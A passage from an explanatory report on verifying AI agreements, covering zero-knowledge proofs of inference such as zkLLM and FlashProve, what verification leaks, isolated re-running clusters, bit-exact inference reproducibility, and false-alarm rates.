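Zero-knowledge proofs could make the isolated computers unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, an operator could prove that it ran the model behind a published commitment on a certain prompt and got a certain reply. The secret data would stay on the operator's machines, and the verifier would check the proof on its own computer.

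The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof, which is falling quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that proving took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026, and the company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prototype can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

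*Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, compares proving times per active parameter and token. The time fell from 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM to 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve, though FlashProve also ran on a newer chip.

Even if proving a reply takes 80 times as much computing as generating it, proving only a sample of replies keeps the added computing small. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add 0.8% to the computing a site needs for its replies. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

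Proofs about training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate for a finished model. The proof contains a single forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps, but it also would not show how much compute the training used. Some earlier systems prove individual training steps, but only for models at least a hundred times smaller.

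Most proof systems for language models also reveal part of the design. They hide the weights, but the proof's structure follows the model's, so the number of layers and attention heads has to be public. Cankaya cites a method that hides the architecture of convolutional networks and reveals only their approximate size.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that leaks more information. The operator commits to every intermediate result of a computation, then opens a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof. But the opened paths include some of the model's weights, so an operator that opened many of them would gradually reveal the model.

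### What would still leak

Even a perfect barrier releases its verdicts. Cankaya adds that a faulty machine could leak one more bit each time it caused a disagreement, because the verifier would notice the missing answer. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

The number of hashes can also reveal how busy a site is, if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic. Inside a training cluster, counting them could reveal far more, because a separate stream of hashes from every network card would give a verifier much the same traffic totals that Liu and colleagues used to infer parallelism strategies. Cankaya's design normally places the taps on the links out of a unit, and the operator can release the hashes in batches or at random times. That would hide the timing of training steps but not the monthly total.

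A verifier's challenges can also reveal information to the operator. If the verifier asked for many samples from one week, the operator could guess that somebody had tipped off the verifier. Choosing samples strictly at random avoids this, but it also prevents the verifier from following up on a lead.

A manifest may reveal when runs took place and how large their files were. Cankaya proposes a detailed private manifest for the isolated computers and an optional public one with broad labels, such as "file download". Even with broad labels, a reader could count the hashes belonging to each object. If each hash covered a megabyte and the label identified a checkpoint, a rival could infer from 5.7 million hashes that the checkpoint was 5.7 terabytes and estimate Llama 3's parameter count.

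An exact re-run of a computation requires the inspected party to disclose most of what it wants to hide. Cankaya lists the chip type, the exact weights, the parallelism strategy, the software versions with any custom code, and the batch size. All of this would stay inside the isolated computers if they worked as intended. If the verifier re-ran the samples on its own premises, it would receive the model itself.

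The wording of the rules also affects what a check reveals, because a verdict of "compliant" confirms whatever the rule requires. One of Cankaya's example rules would forbid advanced models that reason in a form humans can't read. A developer that passed would confirm to its rivals that its best model still reasons in readable text. Negotiations might also reveal information, since a state that fought hard to exempt a technique would give the impression that its companies used it.

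### A system that lists its leaks

Few proposals spell out everything an outsider may learn. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, does this for a system that lets customers check which model answered them. Song's list of permitted leaks includes:

- what the service already tells customers, such as the visible reply, the number of hidden reasoning tokens and the timing of the reply
- the dates of model updates
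- upper limits on the model's size
- the rules for refusing requests, and a public log of outages

Everything else should stay secret, including the weights, the number and width of the layers, the type of attention, the experts, the number formats and the hidden reasoning. Every proof has the same length, so the length reveals nothing. Song also left out a public request counter, because customers could have used it to work out how many requests others were making.

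Readers can use the list to look for leaks it omits. Song found one in the proofs. Because chips round their numbers, an honest computation could occasionally fall outside the proof's tolerance. Whether this happened would depend on the model's hidden calculations, so each failure would reveal something about them. If one reply in a million failed, an attacker could learn something useful after about a million requests. Song's remedy is to calculate the tolerance for each operation so that an honest computation never fails, assuming that the chips round as specified.

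Some of the permitted leaks would be unwelcome under a treaty, such as the dates of model updates, which are part of a developer's schedule. The prototype also leaks more than its list permits, because it does not yet hide a model's broad dimensions from someone comparing different architectures. It is slow, too. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

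Its default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of some part of the computation is wrong. This suits a customer who suspects a company has substituted a cheaper model, but an arms inspector would want a lower threshold. Lowering it to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

### Who trusts the computers?

The isolated computers would process the operator's most valuable secrets, and neither side could be sure what the other had built into them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

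Cankaya replies that the two sides need not trust the same chip. A compromised cluster could not release a false verdict on its own, because the other clusters' results would not match. It also could not send secrets out unnoticed, because the operator sees everything that leaves. The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple ones, such as fibre splitters, which contain no electronics.

The argument is convincing for independent faults, but weaker if the three clusters share a flaw in their hardware or software, because they could then all fail in the same way. They therefore need different suppliers and different code. The standard is also very high, since Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. The working paper leaves open how to power the clusters and how to feed in data and programs securely.

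### Re-running inference and training

A re-run is most useful if it exactly reproduces the original result. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With two significant digits, (100 + 4) + 4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 4, while 100 + (4 + 4) gives 110. Many engineers therefore treat small differences between runs as unavoidable noise, and someone who is cheating could blame a mismatch on that noise.

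*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inference is usually repeatable down to the last bit. Results matched, even across different chips of the same type, whenever the chip type, software, number format, degree of tensor parallelism and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some models in integer formats, where the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The other settings rarely change, so the only extra number the operator would have to log for each forward pass is the batch size.

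Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a verifier would not need the same chips as the operator. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, though one covered a complete forward pass. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised its speed.

These experiments did not include training. Re-running a training step would also mean reproducing the backward pass, the optimiser and the order in which thousands of chips added up their gradients. The computing looks manageable. One Llama 3 step took 16,384 chips about 6.2 seconds, or 28 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 128 H100s could hold one copy of the model and process the 128 shares of the batch in sequence in about 13 minutes. It could check 300 steps in under three days, not counting the time to load the data. But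 each check would have to start from a saved checkpoint, and both the checkpoints and the training text would have to enter the isolated cluster.

Collecting the evidence is also harder for training. A unit that serves users can be small, and its outside links carry mostly text. For training, the monitored unit might have to include the whole cluster, because otherwise the taps would have to handle the much heavier traffic of gradients and checkpoints.

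### False alarms

An honest operator might have to reveal protected details to explain a mismatch, as with anomalies in ordinary records. At 1,000 checks a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would cause a false alarm about every ten days. Song's target for FlashProve-Next is at most one failed proof per million honest replies, which would mean at most one false alarm in almost three years at the same number of checks a day.

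Cankaya recommends extensive testing before an agreement starts, so that both sides know which errors are normal. They would also need a procedure for investigating alarms, revealing more information in stages until they can determine whether the cause was error or malice. Nobody has worked out such a procedure for AI. Without one, a verifier would have to either ignore some alarms, which would weaken deterrence, or keep demanding more data.

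### What exists so far

| Part | Built or tested | Still on paper or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps that copy and store traffic, for example at stock exchanges | A tap for AI sites that releases only hashes and has withstood attacks by hostile experts |
| Isolated re-running | Exact repetition of inference, with a slow emulator | The group of three clusters, and exact re-runs of large training jobs |
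| Confidential computing | Chips on the market, and a demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | A version that could resist a major power |
| Neutral data centre | Nothing yet | The whole facility, including its location and guards |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes for inference, including one for a model with 400 billion parameters | Proofs of a large run's total compute, and proofs that fully hide a language model's architecture |

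The demonstration in the third row is the closest anyone has come to using such a system between organisations. According to Harack, the participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing the data to each other. But they were cooperating and had no reason to attack the system.

Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, and that states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya calls the working paper on taps and isolated clusters a draft and asks readers to point out errors.
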